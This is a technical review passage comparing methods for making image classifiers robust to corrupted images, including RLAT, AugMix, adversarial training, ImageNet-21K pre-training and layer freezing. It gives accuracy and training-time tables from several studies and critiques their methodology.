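Kireev and colleagues tested whether adding RLAT, which perturbs a network's internal signals as well as the pixels, helps a ResNet-18 that already uses strong augmentation. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through an altered image-processing network. Each cell gives accuracy on corrupted images without RLAT, then with it.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
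|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% → 84.1% | 47.5% → 48.8% |
| DeepAugment | 85.3% → 87.8% | not tested |
| AugMix | 86.6% → 88.5% | 52.3% → 54.8% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 88.6% → 89.6% | 59.3% → 61.1% |
| Stylised images | not tested | 53.7% → 54.3% |
| Adversarial noise | not tested | 57.7% → 58.3% |

RLAT helps in every case, but on CIFAR-10 much of its benefit overlaps with that of augmentation. It removes 37% of the errors on corrupted images when used alone, and about 14% when added to AugMix. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the published accuracies at the five severity levels average 86.9% for AugMix alone, not 86.6%. Using 86.9% would reduce RLAT's gain from 1.9 points to 1.6.

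On ImageNet-100, RLAT adds more to AugMix (2.5 points) than to ordinary training (1.3 points). The gain over AugMix appears at all five severity levels, so it is probably real. The 0.6-point gains over training with stylised images and with adversarial noise are less convincing, because the test set is small and Kireev and colleagues tried four radii for each of these combinations, keeping the one that did best on the test corruptions. With stylised images, RLAT slightly lowers accuracy at the highest severity.

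Simpler adversarial training works almost as well as RLAT in these combinations. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reaches 88.3% accuracy with an $\ell_2$ adversary and 87.8% with an $\ell_\infty$ adversary. When AugMix includes the consistency penalty, both reach 89.0%, compared with 89.6% for RLAT.

On ImageNet-100, adding the consistency penalty to AugMix raises corruption accuracy by seven points, nearly three times as much as adding RLAT does. Like adversarial training, the penalty discourages the network from changing its prediction when the image changes, but it uses random alterations instead of searching for the worst one. Adding RLAT on top of AugMix and the penalty lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

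### Training time

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ adversarial | 1.3 hours | 5.8 hours |
| RLAT | 1.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Fast PAT | 9.4 hours | 120 hours |

These times are for a ResNet-18 on one V100 graphics processor, except for Fast PAT's 120 hours. Laidlaw and colleagues reported that time for a larger ResNet-50 on four processors of another type, so it exaggerates the difference between the methods.

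Fast PAT requires extra computation but doesn't improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues report its accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 82.4% in another, both below the 83.4% of plain $\ell_2$ training. The released Fast PAT network for ImageNet-100, which its developers had not tuned for common corruptions, scores 45.2% on corrupted images. This is lower than ordinary training, although Fast PAT does better at the highest severity (29.1% against 25.4%).

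On ImageNet-100, RLAT on its own also gains little for the extra training time, improving accuracy on corrupted images by 1.3 points while taking about 60% longer than ordinary training. Adding Gaussian noise to half the images gains 7.7 points without a search for adversarial perturbations, though clean accuracy falls by 2.8 points. AugMix's consistency penalty also adds computation, because the network has to process three versions of every image.

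### Pre-training on more images

The 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The scores below are 1 minus mCE, in percent.

| Network | Ordinary | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | Adversarial, radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| Swin-B | 45.6 | 56.4 | 39.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 53.2 | 59.6 | 38.8 |

Pre-training improves all three networks, adding 23 points for ViT-B, 11 for Swin-B and about six for ConvNeXt-B. The benchmark's ordinary ViT-B was trained with a weak recipe, which probably inflates both its gain from pre-training and its small gain from adversarial training. Herrmann and colleagues' best ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone would score 47.5 on this scale. Compared with that network, pre-training adds ten points, close to the gain for Swin-B.

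Liu and colleagues suggest that more data keeps a network from fitting one source of images too closely. The larger collection probably also contains more pictures that are already dark, blurred or noisy. The benchmark doesn't test either explanation.

A masked autoencoder is pre-trained without labels, by learning to fill in hidden patches of images. ViT-B scores 49.4 after this pre-training, 15 points above the benchmark's ordinary ViT-B but only about two above Herrmann and colleagues' network. The larger ViT-L scores 56.2 after masked pre-training and 65.3 after pre-training on ImageNet-21K.

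Adversarial images can add to the benefit of pre-training, as PyramidAT did when Herrmann and colleagues used it on ImageNet-21K.

### Changes of style, viewpoint and background

Liu and colleagues also tested their networks on several collections of images that differ from the training images in ways other than corruption. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ObjectNet shows objects at random angles against random backgrounds, and ImageNet-V shows objects from viewpoints chosen to cause errors. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that were hard for a ResNet-50 to classify.

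| Test set | ResNet-50, ordinary → adversarial | Swin-B, ordinary → adversarial | Swin-B, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 35.4% → 40.3% | 46.6% → 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Stylised ImageNet | 7.4% → 13.2% | 17.9% → 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Sketches | 23.0% → 21.8% | 32.4% → 39.3% | 45.1% |
| ObjectNet | 17.9% → 9.1% | 25.5% → 15.5% | 28.8% |
| Unusual viewpoints (ImageNet-V) | 12.5% → 7.5% | 20.2% → 11.8% | 22.7% |
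| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.1% → 2.6% | 35.8% → 13.1% | 51.8% |

Adversarial training mostly helps when the style changes but the shape doesn't, and it hurts when the viewpoint or background changes. ConvNeXt-B follows the same pattern as Swin-B, gaining 5.5 points on renditions and losing 10 on ObjectNet. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models' greater reliance on shape doesn't carry over to objects seen from unfamiliar angles.

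Adversarial training costs ResNet-50 about an eighth of its clean accuracy but half of its accuracy on ObjectNet, so lower clean accuracy explains only part of the ObjectNet loss. The small gain on ImageNet-A is little evidence of robustness, because that dataset consists of photographs chosen because this kind of network gets them wrong, and ResNet-50 already had almost no correct answers there without adversarial training.

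The gains on renditions may depend on large perturbations. Kireev and colleagues used small radii, which suit corruptions, to train their ImageNet-100 networks adversarially, and tested them on the matching categories of ImageNet-R. Accuracy was 33.2% with both ordinary training and $\ell_2$ adversarial training, and 33.1% with RLAT. On Stylised ImageNet, both adversarial methods improved accuracy by 1.1 points. A radius that helps with noise may be too small to change how much a network relies on shape, although the network and dataset also differ from those in the benchmark.

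Augmentation doesn't transfer reliably either. AugMix lowered accuracy on renditions from 33.2% to 31.5%, while stylised training raised it to 35.1%. Adding RLAT to stylised training raised accuracy further, to 37.0%.

### Detection and segmentation

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it for another task. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) tested whether corruption robustness survives fine-tuning. It compared an ordinary ResNet-50, one trained with adversarial noise, one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and Swin-T, a transformer of similar size. The tasks were finding objects in COCO photographs, labelling every pixel in ADE20K scenes, and classifying CIFAR-10 images.

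They measured how much of its clean performance each network lost on corrupted images:

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{average performance on corrupted images}}{\text{performance on clean images}}.$$

The table gives this drop after fine-tuning the whole network, so lower is better.

| Network | COCO detection | ADE20K segmentation | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 26.5% | 24.4% | 5.4% |
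| ResNet-50, adversarial noise | 23.6% | 23.6% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 21.8% | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Swin-T | 18.1% | 15.3% | 7.3% |

Fine-tuning removes much of the benefit of robust training. Yamada and Otani also ran the detection and segmentation tests with the ImageNet weights frozen, training only the parts added for the new task. Averaging their figures over the 15 corruptions shows that training with adversarial noise reduces the performance drop on ADE20K by about nine points when the weights are frozen, but by less than one point after full fine-tuning. For DeepAugment with AugMix, the benefit shrinks from 11 points to three.

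On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 loses the smallest share of its accuracy, so robust training on ImageNet did not help there. Yamada and Otani also report that the robustness of adversarially trained networks does not transfer to downstream tasks.

They attribute Swin-T's advantage to its architecture, which fine-tuning can't erase. They also describe the network as having had no special robustness training, but Swin's usual ImageNet recipe includes strong augmentation. A ConvNeXt trained with a similar recipe would have been a better comparison than an ordinary ResNet-50.

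Pre-training Swin-B on the larger ImageNet collection instead of the standard one also reduced its drop on segmentation from 17.3% to 13.0%.

### Two studies from 2026

Despite its title, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* tests augmentation with known corruptions, not adversarial training. Fine-tuning a pre-trained ViT-B/16 on 10,000 images with the strongest blur raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but hardly changed its accuracy on noisy or clean ones. Rusak and colleagues found that training on noise helped much more broadly, with a 4.8-point gain on corruptions other than noise. They used far more images, kept half of them clean and tuned the noise level, any of which could explain the difference. The ViT may also have had less to gain because of its pre-training.

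The other study, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), compared the features that a ResNet's first layers compute from clean images with those they compute from corrupted ones. The two sets were most similar early in training and then became less so. The study also found that AugMix and Mixup make the deeper layers more robust but barely affect the first ones.

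One method freezes a network's first layers early in training. Another resets these layers to their early weights partway through and then trains them very slowly. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, freezing raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%. Discrete Adversarial Training scored 41.1% in the same comparison and took 3.5 times the computation of ordinary training, while freezing adds none.

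One of their own tests casts doubt on the explanation. On ImageNet-100, a ResNet-18 did at least as well when they froze its first layers at the very start of training, while the weights were still random, as when they waited up to 40 epochs. The benefit may therefore come from limiting what the first layers can learn rather than from preserving robust features that they learned early.

Yang and colleagues also combined their methods with AugMix. Resetting the first layers of an AugMix network improved mCE from 71.7% to 68.9% but lowered clean accuracy by two points. Before the reset, that network was only five points better in mCE than a standard ResNet-50, or about four points better in corruption accuracy. The AugMix network that Rusak and colleagues tested was nine points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one, so part of that larger gain probably came from other features of its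 training recipe.

### The best results on ImageNet-C

Yang and colleagues' highest score for a ResNet-50 is 46.5%, which they reached by combining the reset method with an improved training recipe. They don't report the recipe's score without the reset. Rusak and colleagues had already reached 52.6% in 2020 with adversarial noise and stylised images. Mao and colleagues did better in 2022 by combining DeepAugment, AugMix and Discrete Adversarial Training, with an mCE of 50.8% (lower is better). Augmentation accounts for about 23 points of their improvement over ordinary training, and adversarial training for fewer than three.

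The lowest mCE in these studies is 31.4%, from Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-H, a very large transformer. The same network had an mCE of 33.9% without adversarial training. Liu and colleagues' best network, a ViT-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, reached 34.7% without adversarial training. Newer and larger models may since have beaten all three results.
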